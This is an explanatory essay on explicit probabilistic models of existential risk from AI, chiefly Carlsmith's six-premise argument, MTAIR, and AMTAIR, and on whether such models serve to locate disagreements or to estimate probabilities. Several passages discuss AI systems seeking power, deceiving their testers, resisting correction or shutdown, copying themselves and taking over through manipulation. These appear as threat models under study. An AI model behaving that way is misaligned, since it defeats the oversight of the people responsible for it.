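# What explicit AI risk models are good for: finding disagreements or estimating probabilities

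## Risk models, probabilities and cruxes: the background

An explicit risk model is a written set of claims or variables, with stated links between them, that a reader can use to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Since 2016, researchers have built several such models for artificial intelligence. They usually concern an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, caused by people losing control of AI systems. Some fit on a page as a list of premises with a percentage beside each, while others link a hundred or more variables in specialized software.

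The percentages in an AI risk model are credences, or degrees of confidence. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so a modeller who assigns 40% to a premise is reporting how strongly they believe it. They could skip the model and give one credence for the catastrophe itself. Decomposition instead splits that question into steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

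### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A, or P(B | A), is the probability of B in the cases where A holds:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Turned around, the formula gives the probability that both things happen: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Suppose that rain falls on 20% of days and that the grass gets wet on 82% of the rainy ones. Then about 16% of all days (0.20 × 0.82) have both rain and wet grass. The chain rule extends this to any number of steps, each conditional on all the steps before it:

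P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The conditions matter. Suppose the grass is wet on 46% of all days, rainy or dry. Multiplying 20% by 46% would give 9%, just over half the right answer, because wet grass is much more common when it rains.

The overall probability of wet grass is the sum of the branches. If the grass gets wet on 37% of dry days, the total is (20% × 82%) + (80% × 37%) = 46%.

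### Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

Why would grass be wet on a dry day? A sprinkler would explain it, and with the sprinkler the example has three variables, enough for a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows without loops, in which each variable has probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on formal models of AI risk, uses this textbook case. One arrow runs from rain to the sprinkler, since people water less when it rains, and both rain and the sprinkler have arrows to the wet grass. The probability of any full combination is then the product of one term per variable:

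P(rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler | rain) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler)

The chapter sets the probability of rain at 20% and gives the probability that the grass is wet for each combination of its two causes, rain and the sprinkler. Suppose the sprinkler runs on 10% of rainy days and 40% of dry days.

| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability of this combination | Probability that the grass is wet | Both together |
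|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 2% | 99% | 2.0% |
| yes | off | 18% | 80% | 14.4% |
| no | on | 32% | 90% | 28.8% |
| no | off | 48% | 1% | 0.5% |

The last column adds up to 45.7%, of which rain accounts for 16.4 points. The table can also be used to reason from effect to cause. Someone who finds the grass wet should raise the probability of rain from 20% to about 36%, which is rain's share of the total. The table also distinguishes observing an event from causing it. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should lower the probability of rain to about 6%, because people mostly water on dry days, but turning the sprinkler on reveals nothing about the weather, so the probability should stay at 20%.

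In a network this small, every variable connects to every other. Larger networks leave out some arrows to save work, and leaving out an arrow assumes that one variable has no direct influence on another. Two people can therefore disagree about which arrows to include as well as about the probabilities.

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network that may also contain decisions and the values of outcomes. Suppose a gardener chooses the evening before whether to run the sprinkler, and that wet grass is worth 10 units to him and the water costs 4. Running the sprinkler gives wet grass with a probability of 92%, so it is worth 5.2 units on average, against 1.7 for leaving it off. If he knew that rain was coming, leaving it off would be better, at 8.0 units against 5.9 for running it. His best choice therefore depends on whether it will rain, even though he has no control over that.

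*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) presents an argument about AI risk as a layered influence diagram of roughly 150 objects, built by members of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project. Users can enter their own probabilities with sliders and watch the result change. The diagram also includes cruder arguments from analogy, and users can decide how much weight to give these relative to the step-by-step model at its core.

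### Carlsmith's six premises

That core came from an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked on existential risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument for worrying about uncontrolled AI into six premises and gave each a probability. His report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that have a reasonably accurate understanding of how gaining power would affect those plans. Power helps with almost any objective, so such a system with faulty objectives would have a reason to seek power and to resist people who tried to correct it.

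Each premise below assumes the ones above it, and all of them concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
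| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to about 5%. He gave the second premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the work, leaving little need for an AI that plans. On the third, he expected ordinary testing to expose many faults unless a system actively deceived its testers, which he thought possible but a fairly specific behaviour. On the fourth, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and he noted that companies have strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. His doubt about the fifth was that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane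 Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of humanity.

As a Bayesian network, the argument is a row of six yes-or-no variables. Six such variables could require as many as 63 numbers, since the probability of each might differ for every combination of earlier answers. Carlsmith needed only six because he followed a single path, the one on which every answer is yes. Such a model is conjunctive, meaning that every step must occur for the catastrophe it describes. The product of the six probabilities leaves out other ways AI might ruin the future, for instance if someone built dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity although the incentives were weak. Carlsmith therefore called estimates from his premises lower bounds, and said that he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for what they miss.

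The 5% is a point estimate, a single number for an uncertain quantity, and he did not claim it was precise. Using low values for every premise gave about 0.1%, and using high values gave about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind. He gave numbers anyway because he thought they were better than phrases such as "significant risk" for communicating his best guess and making disagreement productive.

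In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He did not update the six probabilities in the report, so a reader cannot tell from them which premise's probability had changed.

Carlsmith (2023) later gave the reason in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Soon after publication, he had noticed what his numbers implied. He had put 65% on the systems being built and 5% on catastrophe. Dividing the second by the first gives a probability of about 8% for catastrophe once the systems exist. So he was predicting that, when faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel about 92% sure that things would be all right. He did not believe that prediction, and expected to be more than "8% scared." If the 65% stood, a total above 10% puts the conditional probability above 15%.

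He traced the error to estimating a conditional probability while the condition still seems abstract, and illustrated it with invented numbers. Someone is 80% sure that a coming AI model will be alarmingly capable. They will put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 42% (80% × 50% plus 20% × 10%). But because the alarming model still seems abstract, they use 20% instead of 50% for that case and get 18%. When the model appears, they jump to 50%, even though they already expected such a model.

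The rule behind the example is that today's credence should equal the average of the credences one might hold later, each weighted by its probability. A person can consistently expect to become more worried, as long as a smaller chance of becoming much less worried balances it. But Carlsmith called it a judgement call whether to trust one's future fear. For instance, someone with a phobia of flying should not raise his estimate of a crash today because he knows he will panic on the plane.

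### Three meanings of "crux"

People who work with these models often say that they want to find the cruxes, and the word has at least three meanings.

In the sense closest to ordinary argument, a crux is an underlying belief that supports one person's conclusion and could change that conclusion if the belief changed. Sabien gives this definition in *Double Crux*, a chapter in the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills in workshops. For example, someone may favour school dress codes because he thinks they reduce distraction and soften differences of wealth between pupils. If he learns that they do neither, he may drop the conclusion, or find that he had other reasons he had never stated. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that could change either one's mind about the main question.

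Sabien's procedure starts by defining terms precisely. The reason he gave was a finding by Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s, that analysts who had all accepted the phrase "serious possibility" for a report took it to mean probabilities anywhere from 20% to 80%.

Modellers often use "crux" to mean a disputed node, a variable in a shared diagram to which people assign different probabilities. AI risk models have many such nodes. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, one expert commonly says 15% where another says 80%, and the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy differed widely over his premises.

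Forecasters use "crux" differently, for a question about a future event whose answer they expect to change beliefs most. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions). The interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would lead participants to revise their views on AI risk substantially. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, was looking for "informative cruxes" and scored the questions by how far their answers should shift a person's probability of extinction. In the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which brought together people concerned about AI and sceptics, a crux is a question whose answer should bring the two groups' views closer together. One of the strongest it found is whether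 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group will report by 2030 that AI has dangerous capabilities such as copying itself without help or avoiding shutdown.

A disputed node need not be a crux in either of the other senses. For example, suppose Ann accepts all of Carlsmith's numbers, which put the risk at 5.1%. Ben agrees with her on the first four premises but gives the fifth 1% instead of 40%, and the sixth 50% instead of 95%, so his total is 0.07%. Both think that a 1% risk would justify heavy public spending on prevention, so Ann supports the spending and Ben opposes it.

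The wider gap, 45 points, is on the sixth premise, that the loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. If Ben adopted Ann's figure for it, his total would rise to 0.13%, and if Ann adopted his, hers would fall to 2.7%. Neither would change sides on the spending. But if Ben adopted Ann's figure for the fifth premise, his total would rise to 2.7%, and if Ann adopted his, hers would fall to 0.13%. Either of them would then change sides, so the fifth premise is a crux for both, which makes it a double crux.

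Even the fifth premise may be useless to a forecaster. It says that AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower everybody, and no event in the next few years is likely to settle that. A forecasting question has to resolve while the answer can still help. The answer also has to be uncertain beforehand, because a result that everyone expects will usually change nobody's mind. The question about METR meets both conditions. It is not one of Carlsmith's premises, but its answer would be evidence about several of them.

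The choice of diagram also affects which disagreements are visible. In an appendix, Carlsmith compressed his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again reached about 5%. The shorter version has no premise about incentives, so he lowered his figure for the difficulty of building safe systems from 40% to 35% to compensate. Two people who disagreed only about incentives could trace their disagreement to a node in the long version, but in the short version they would seem to disagree about engineering. According to *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, people also often disagree because they see the world differently, so a variable that is central to one person's thinking may be absent from another's.

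### Three views of what the models are for

Some researchers value the models mainly for showing where people disagree. Carlsmith, for example, told commenters on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that explicit premises let them agree or disagree in finer detail than a single overall figure would. Others want the probability itself, because anyone who must weigh AI against other dangers needs some idea of how large the risk is. Critics hold that both the probabilities and the diagrams make guesses look more rigorous than they are.

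## The case for using models to find disagreements

Researchers who value risk models for locating disagreement distrust the single overall figure because it doesn't show the reasons behind it. Two people can agree on the probability of catastrophe but disagree about most of the steps leading to it, or they can be far apart on the probability because of only one or two steps. Both can happen even in a model with only six premises, such as Carlsmith's.

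### Three people and six premises

Take two invented people, B and C, who accept Carlsmith's premises as he wrote them but put their own probabilities on them.

| Premise | Carlsmith | B | B's figure divided by Carlsmith's | Share of the gap between them | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.31 | 12% | 90% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 95% | 1.19 | 8% | 90% |
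| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 85% | 2.13 | 34% | 10% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 1.38 | 15% | 90% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 80% | 2.00 | 31% | 75% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 1.00 | 0% | 95% |
| Product | 5.1% | 46.9% | 9.14 | 100% | 5.2% |

B's total is about nine times Carlsmith's. That ratio is the product of the six ratios above it, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs. The natural logarithm of 9.14 is 2.21. Premise 3, on how hard it is to build systems that never seek power, contributes 0.75 (34%), and premise 5, on whether people could recover after a trillion-dollar disaster, contributes 0.69 (31%). Together they account for about 65% of the gap on a log scale.

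Percentage points would give a less stable answer. If Carlsmith used B's figure for premise 3, his total would rise by 6 points, but if B used Carlsmith's, B's total would fall by 25. In both cases, the total would change by a factor of 2.13.

B and Carlsmith should therefore discuss premises 3 and 5 before incentives. Even if B adopted Carlsmith's figures for both premises, B's total would fall only to 11%, which is twice Carlsmith's.

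Carlsmith and C are in the opposite position. Their totals are about the same, but C gives premise 3 only 10%, a quarter of Carlsmith's figure, and is more pessimistic than Carlsmith about four of the other five. Those higher figures multiply the total by four, which cancels the effect of premise 3, so comparing only the totals would miss these disagreements.

New evidence would reveal the difference. If research convinced all three that safe systems really are much harder to build, Carlsmith's total would rise to 13%, C's to 52% and B's to 55%. C's estimate, which had differed from B's by a factor of nine, would then be close to B's and far from Carlsmith's. Even before such evidence arrives, C and Carlsmith have reason to want different research. C's optimism depends on a single premise, so C should be eager to see it tested, while Carlsmith's doubts are spread over several.

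The example works because all three accept the same steps, which real experts don't always do. When Open Philanthropy asked other researchers for their own figures, a few were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's division into premises, and *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* leaves their totals blank. Comparing percentages cannot locate a disagreement with someone who rejects the steps. Finding it requires comparing diagrams, and several groups of researchers drew diagrams before they had any percentages to put in them.

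### Barrett and Baum's pathways

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers apply to accidents at nuclear power plants. The accident is at the top. Below each event are the events that could cause it, joined by AND if all of them must happen and by OR if any one is enough.

The accident in their tree starts with an AI that can improve itself and ends with a far more intelligent successor doing catastrophic harm. It requires six conditions: such a route to superintelligence exists, somebody builds the first system, containment fails, attempts to give the system safe goals fail, it doesn't arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it. Barrett and Baum then broke several of these conditions down further and added boxes for decisions, such as setting up boards to review risky projects,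 with arrows to the events each decision might affect.

They gave no probabilities, but wrote that "even without quantified parameters, the models can serve as communication tools" and that the diagrams could also guide action. They expected readers to learn from the diagrams where the main uncertainties are and which early events to watch for.

The most useful device for showing disagreement is a gate labelled "AND/OR?", which marks places where researchers did not know how the parts fit together. One such gate connects two possible failures: designers may not build adequate safety measures into the AI before launch, and people may not keep it safe while it improves itself. If either set of measures would be enough on its own, both must fail before the AI's goals become unsafe, so the gate is an AND. If safety needs both sets, one failure is enough, so the gate is an OR.

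As an invented example, if the two kinds of failure were independent and each had a probability of 50%, the goals would end up unsafe with a probability of 25% under AND and 75% under OR. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of each failure and still differ by a factor of three because they chose different gates. Barrett and Baum suggested that a later version could put a probability on each reading of the gate, and someone who found both equally likely would get 50%. Without using any numbers, Barrett and Baum concluded from the published literature and from trying to draw the model that one of the key uncertainties in the subject is which combination of measures would make an AI's goals safe.

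The diagram also forced them to state an assumption that others would dispute. They assumed, for the purposes of the paper, that losing control of humanity's future to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Carlsmith's sixth premise is nearly the opposite, and he gave it a 95% probability.

Their claim that the diagram would help people communicate appeared together with the diagram, in a version dated April 2016, so it was a prediction. They did not present the diagram as a substitute for numbers. They called quantifying it "an important task for future work" and saw uncertainty about the values as a reason to go carefully, not to give up. To estimate what encouraging safety research would achieve, for example, a modeller might need a separate figure for each of 30 ways of failing to make an AI's goals safe. There are three approaches to the problem, five kinds of failure under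 each, and two periods in which each failure might occur.

### From Cottier and Shah's map to MTAIR

In August 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a map of disputed hypotheses about AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its overseers intend. Each box holds a hypothesis, an argument, a research approach or a disaster scenario, and arrows connect boxes that make one another more or less plausible. The map has no probabilities. One box is about whether the first AI with general abilities will behave like a single agent with a goal, and another is about whether a collection of separate systems would be more competent than one integrated system. A researcher who answers no to the first question and yes to the second has less reason to prepare for one AI that seeks power.

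Cottier and Shah made their map to help researchers identify disagreements and discuss them more productively. They acknowledged that it was too coarse to capture everyone's views.

Readers responded with detailed objections, which is some evidence that a map can make criticism more specific. One asked why an arrow led from goal-directed AI to humans losing out economically. A maker of the map answered that he had not written the reason down and could only reconstruct it. He had left out another arrow because the link seemed too weak to justify more clutter. Other readers said the map left out whole subjects, such as when advanced AI might arrive, deliberate misuse, and whether developers would be careful without outside pressure. In October 2021, a reader who had begun rebuilding the map in Bayesian network software to add probabilities listed several arrows that seemed to be missing. One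 of these would have led from the hypothesis that current machine learning will scale up to general AI to the scenario with many powerful AIs.

Missing arrows matter more once a model includes probabilities. In a Bayesian network, each missing arrow is an assumption about the world, but in Cottier and Shah's map an arrow may be missing only because the diagram was already crowded.

By then a larger team was extending the map through the MTAIR project, which began with a year of funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, and its members published the model in instalments from 2021.

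The top level of the model consists of modules, each of which opens into its own diagram. Some cover inputs: progress in hardware, AI methods and neuroscience, competition between developers, and arguments by analogy, for instance from human evolution. These lead to modules on the possible routes to high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that can do the intellectual work people do) and on how fast abilities would grow afterwards. Another module covers mesa-optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system with an objective of its own, and others cover research on making AI safe. The model ends in two kinds of failure. In one, an AI or a coalition gains decisive power over everybody else and causes a catastrophe. In the other, people gradually lose control, which can happen without anyone seizing power.

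An arrow in this model means that information about the first variable should change the probability of the second, even if the first does not cause the second. The team's example starts with the dispute over whether high-level machines will act as agents. The answer affects how likely the machines are to try to modify themselves or design successors. A second dispute is whether they could succeed, which affects the chance of a very rapid growth in abilities, and so of catastrophe. Two people who disagree about agents can follow the arrows to see which of their other beliefs the disagreement affects. The arrows are less help to someone who wants to know what a policy would achieve, because they represent only evidence and do not distinguish observing an event from causing it.

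The team distinguished disagreements about numbers from more fundamental ones. If one person gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2030 and another is 90% sure it will not arrive before 2050, one variable can represent both views. Someone who expects AI to be safe by default and someone who thinks almost no possible AI would be safe probably disagree about how the parts of the problem connect, and the model needs to represent both views. The team also planned variables for doubts about the model itself, such as how reliable long-range forecasts are and whether the model's structure was wrong.

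In 2021 they treated the map as the first half of the project. For the second half, they planned to collect probabilities from experts and calculate results that would help people make decisions. A finished model might give the probability that transformative AI arrives by a certain date, that a particular catastrophe happens, or that a particular safety approach prevents it. The model would use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs and counts how often each outcome occurs. Users could run the model on one expert's answers, a weighted average of several experts' answers, or their own figures.

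### Sorting cards before asking for numbers

Later in 2021, the team explained that they were not yet asking anybody for probabilities because they first had to know that everyone understood the questions in the same way. A predicted date for high-level machine intelligence is of little use if respondents have different machines in mind or think the concept is confused. Asking whether mesa-optimisers will emerge is harder still, because researchers disagree about what counts as one. People who are not already worried about the problem often don't know the term well enough to give a useful answer, so a survey would over-represent people who are already worried about it.

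Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble were therefore working on elicitation methods that start with concepts. The main one was pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. A participant receives cards with terms from AI and AI safety, and groups them in whatever way seems useful for understanding the terms. The participant talks through the choices while sorting, and can add cards for missing ideas or duplicate a card that belongs in two groups. An interviewer asks why two cards are together, how the groups are related, and whether other people would agree. The session produces the final arrangement of the cards and the interviewer's notes. The team hoped to find where several experts' concepts conflict by comparing their arrangements.

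Card sorting might reveal disagreements that a table of percentages cannot. To use invented cards as an example, if one expert groups "deception" with "deliberate planning" and another groups it with "training errors", they may give the same probability for "the AI deceives its testers" while imagining different events. But the team had not worked out how to summarise the results, except by discussing each session at length. Statistical methods for card sorts exist, but the team thought they suited simpler sorting tasks with clearer questions.

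The team also had to decide who counts as an expert. They expected to rely mostly on people in AI safety for questions of definition, but they might need machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists for other questions. Someone who understands how the parts fit together may be a poor forecaster. The team was interested in combining specialists, who could supply useful ways of thinking about the problem, with generalist forecasters, who might be better at estimating probabilities.

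### A finding or a fallback

In the same discussion, the MTAIR team wrote that their conceptual model might be more valuable than the estimates. They also wrote that the card sorting might teach them little about the field, and they hoped feedback from advisers and decision-makers would settle the question.

When the team made the remark, they had tried card sorting only among themselves and had collected no estimates to compare with the map, so it could not have been a finding. They had not attempted the calculation, so the remark was not simply an excuse for its failure, and Cottier and Shah, whose work they were extending, had wanted a map of disagreements from the start.

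Even so, the emphasis shifted after 2021, when the map was a step towards probabilities that decision-makers could use. In June 2022, the abstract of the summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), gave the purpose as "better discussions and debates about the issues involved". The abstract described software that "can incorporate probability estimates", but it reported no estimates. The project seems to have fallen back on an aim it had always had.

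The planned expert elicitation probably never went beyond the team. The 2022 abstract mentions a literature review and "engagement with experts", which could mean no more than comments on drafts. The model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses experts' probabilities that Open Philanthropy had collected for its review of Carlsmith's report. Neither the abstract nor the article has any results from card sorting with outside experts. Elicitation would also have been hard to arrange, because the laboratory's funding lasted one year and the team had recognised that the researchers whose views mattered most had the least time to spare.

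The 2023 article combined the two aims again. It let readers calculate a probability of catastrophe, and it recommended modelling as a way for opposing sides to talk to each other. It argued that people in poorly understood fields drift into advocacy, and that each side interprets the evidence within a framework the other does not share. A model would turn the conversation to particular assumptions. The article's authors had seen this happen in a dispute over old oil platforms, but not yet with AI.

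### Steps that people read differently

In a comment below the 2023 article, one of the model's builders described presenting it at a workshop with fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. The participants worked through several stories of how AI might take over and tried to match them to the model's steps, which closely follow Carlsmith's premises.

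The participants had the most trouble with the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4. A sudden takeover might cause that much damage first, but they also considered a silent coup through manipulation and economic pressure, and a system that people trust with more and more power until it has acquired its resources legally. Neither need cause an obvious disaster along the way. Some participants also wondered whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion. Someone who is very worried and expects a silent takeover would have to give premise 4 a low probability, so the model's risk estimate would be misleadingly low.

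Premise 3, on the difficulty of building safe systems, had a different problem. The participants read it to mean that at least one misaligned system would exist somewhere, and that any given system in use would have a reasonable chance of being misaligned. According to the organiser, this reading is the best way to make the argument logically valid. But it also allows for other advanced systems that are safe, so the later premises have to cover several worlds. Careful developers may already be using safe AI for defence, or earlier accidents may have provoked a strong response. A dangerous system may improve too quickly for anyone to react, or the transition may be slow and every system misaligned. To give one figure for premise 4, a participant has to estimate the chance of massive damage in each world and weight it by how likely that world is.

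A single premise can hide disagreement, just as a total probability can. Two people who both assign 65% to premise 4 may be thinking mainly of different scenarios.

Several participants proposed splitting premise 3 into 3a, how likely developers are to build misaligned systems, and 3b, how hard it is to build aligned ones. They also wanted the model to be clearer about whether anyone would detect the misalignment, since that affects the decision to deploy a system. The split might change the comparison between Carlsmith and C above. C's 10% could be an answer to 3b, if C thinks that safe systems will be fairly easy to build but that careless developers will build dangerous ones anyway. In that case, C and Carlsmith might differ much less about 3a than 10% and 40% suggest, and their disagreement about premise 3, which seemed to be their only one, would partly be a matter of wording.

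The participants agreed that "advanced capabilities" was too vague and suggested replacing it with measurable skills, such as hacking, economic manipulation or spreading propaganda. This brought out a substantive disagreement about which skills matter most. The order in which an AI gains them could also matter. An AI that understands its strategic position before it can plan well might try to manipulate people clumsily and get caught, which would serve as a warning. An AI with dangerous skills but little understanding of its situation could not organise a takeover, but it might still do something as harmful as releasing a biological weapon.

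A related problem affects premise 1, which is about when the systems become possible. Published forecasts are usually about other kinds of AI, such as artificial general intelligence, which forecasters often define by tests of human-level performance, or transformative AI, which they define by its effect on the world. Carlsmith's premise is about planning, strategically aware systems. An AI could match people at every task that takes less than a minute of thought and still fall well short of his description. The organiser warned that anyone who starts from a forecast of general AI and adjusts it is likely to stay too close to the original date.

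Finally, the diagram left out some catastrophes. The participants thought it encouraged people to equate survival with preventing a takeover, when rapid technological and social change might also end badly without any AI seeking power.

The workshop is modest evidence that models help to locate disagreements. The only record is the organiser's summary, which doesn't give the number of participants or their probabilities before or after. The discussion was specific, but most of it exposed faults in the model's steps. Apart from the question of which capabilities matter most, it did not identify which premises separated the participants' views. This may be the natural order, since people cannot usefully compare their probabilities for a premise until they interpret it in the same way. But it means that a model needs correcting before it can help people find their disagreements, and that whoever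 writes the first version determines which faults people spend their time on.

### Extracting maps from texts

Drawing these maps takes a lot of work. In the preface to his thesis, Valentin Jakob Meyer credited the MTAIR team with proving that formal models of AI risk arguments were possible, "even if arduously manual". *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes AMTAIR (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling), a program that uses language models to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network.

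Meyer's chapter *AMTAIR* describes the program's two stages. In the first, a language model lists the claims in a text and which claims influence which, as an indented outline with the final outcome at the top. A person can then check the outline. In the second, the program writes a question for every probability the network needs, and a language model looks for answers in the text, including those the author expressed only in words.

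The rain and sprinkler example shows the difference between the two stages. Meyer's test text had three sentences, one of them roughly that people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. The program drew the right arrows and converted "usually don't" into a probability of 1%. Another reader might have chosen 10%, the figure in the background section. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should put the chance of rain at 0.6% with the first figure and 6% with the second.

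When run on Carlsmith's report, the program produced a map with 23 variables and 29 arrows. His six premises form a simple chain, and the larger map also includes influences he discussed in the text, including competitive incentives, deception, and corrections that might interrupt the process. A disagreement about deception would be visible on this map, whereas the six-premise version would fold it into the 40% probability for premise 3.

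For the thesis, two readers with experience in formal logic independently mapped a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk. According to Meyer, they agreed almost perfectly on the main risk factors and how these connect to AI, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. A phrase such as "may intensify cyber warfare" could reasonably mean anything from 40% to 70%. Each reader needed four to six hours, while the program took less than two minutes.

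If that pattern held up, it would support the people who value the map most, because it would mean that turning prose into a diagram preserves an argument's structure much better than its probabilities. But two readers of one paper are very little evidence, and Meyer gave no numerical measure of their agreement. The readers also agreed only on what Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had claimed. Experts with opposing views of AI might agree just as closely on the paper's structure and reject its argument.

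Some of the structure also comes from the format. A Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so the language model is instructed to look for feedback loops and represent them without a loop. An argument that competition speeds up AI development, which in turn intensifies competition, has to lose one of its two arrows or be rearranged in some other way. Many of the numbers are missing too, because a variable with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of eight combinations, and hardly any author supplies these. The program fills in missing values by assuming the greatest possible uncertainty, so some of the figures in a finished network may not be anyone's estimates.

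Mistakes also go unnoticed. In the table of results for the sprinkler example, the sprinkler runs 45% of the time and the grass is wet 32% of the time, but the conditional probabilities in the same table imply almost exactly the reverse. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the thesis lists probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65% for Carlsmith's six premises. Most of these are not his figures, and they multiply to 6.4%, although the stated total is 5%. Someone using that list to find the source of a disagreement with Carlsmith would be working from the wrong figures.

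In *Discussion*, a later chapter, Meyer responded to the objection that another team might extract a different map by making different choices. He argued that if the maps were similar, the method would be robust, and if they differed, the source must be ambiguous, which is worth knowing. This reply has some merit, since he reported that the program often had trouble determining whether one claim supported another because the source's author had never made it clear. But under his reply, no result would count against the method, even though differences between maps could also come from the program.

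In the chapter, Meyer also wrote that theory suggests comparing extracted maps would reveal which differences lead experts to different conclusions. The abstract described the validation so far as preliminary. He had mapped individual arguments, but had not extracted maps from two authors who disagree and checked with them whether the differences between the maps explained their disagreement.

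## The case for estimating the probability

Deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe means weighing the cost of each option against the harm it might prevent, and that benefit depends on how likely the harm is. A map of disagreements doesn't provide that probability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that "scenarios without estimation cannot support real decision-making trade-offs."

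Suppose a government values avoiding an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion and could spend $10 billion on a safety programme that would cut the risk by a tenth. If the probability of catastrophe without the programme is p, the expected benefit is p × 10% × $100 trillion. This equals the cost when p is 0.1%, so the programme is worth funding if the risk is higher than that.

A minister who declines to estimate the risk still has to approve or reject the programme. If he accepts the other figures and rejects it, he is in effect assuming that the risk is below 0.1%, and the assumption is hard to criticise because he never stated it. But a decision shows only whether someone puts the risk above or below the break-even point. Two people who put it at 1% and 20% could both approve the programme and still disagree about the risk. And a minister might put the risk at 10% and still reject the programme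 because he doubts that it would work.

In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that speakers at congressional hearings and policy workshops assume the risk from AI is big enough to matter but seldom state the belief they start from. Published estimates from experts and accurate forecasters let a speaker say that he is much less worried than they are, or that they missed something important, even if the estimates are wrong. Karger compared the estimates to surveys of economists' expectations about inflation and growth, which go back to the 1960s and show how opinion changes.

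The comparison is weaker on accuracy, because economists learn each year what inflation was. Karger acknowledged that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the institute's figures could be too high or too low.

Karger's own example of what the probabilities can reveal came from the institute's project with concerned people and sceptics. The concerned group put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The institute also asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including AI halving the population and greatly reducing human wellbeing. On that question the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. He concluded that they disagreed largely about timing, which nobody would have learned from the labels "concerned" and "sceptic". Since the second question also covered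 more outcomes, timing may not fully explain why the gap narrowed.

Numbers are also necessary for deciding which disagreements deserve attention. Suppose a diagram shows two independent routes to catastrophe, and one expert gives them probabilities of 10% and 0.1%. A second expert who agrees about the first route but puts the second at 1%, ten times higher, differs on the total by less than one percentage point. An expert who agrees about the second route but puts the first at 15% differs by about five points. Without the numbers, the diagram would not show which disagreement matters more. Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* used a numerical analysis to argue that researchers should pay less attention to when AI will arrive and more to whether the alignment problem will turn out to be easy. Bates also acknowledged that his more radical results depended on quite specific assumptions about the model's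 structure.

### Carlsmith's premises in an interactive model

The interactive model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* runs in Analytica, a program for building influence diagrams. The user chooses a time frame, such as the period up to 2070, and then enters a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises. The program shows the product of the probabilities up to each premise.

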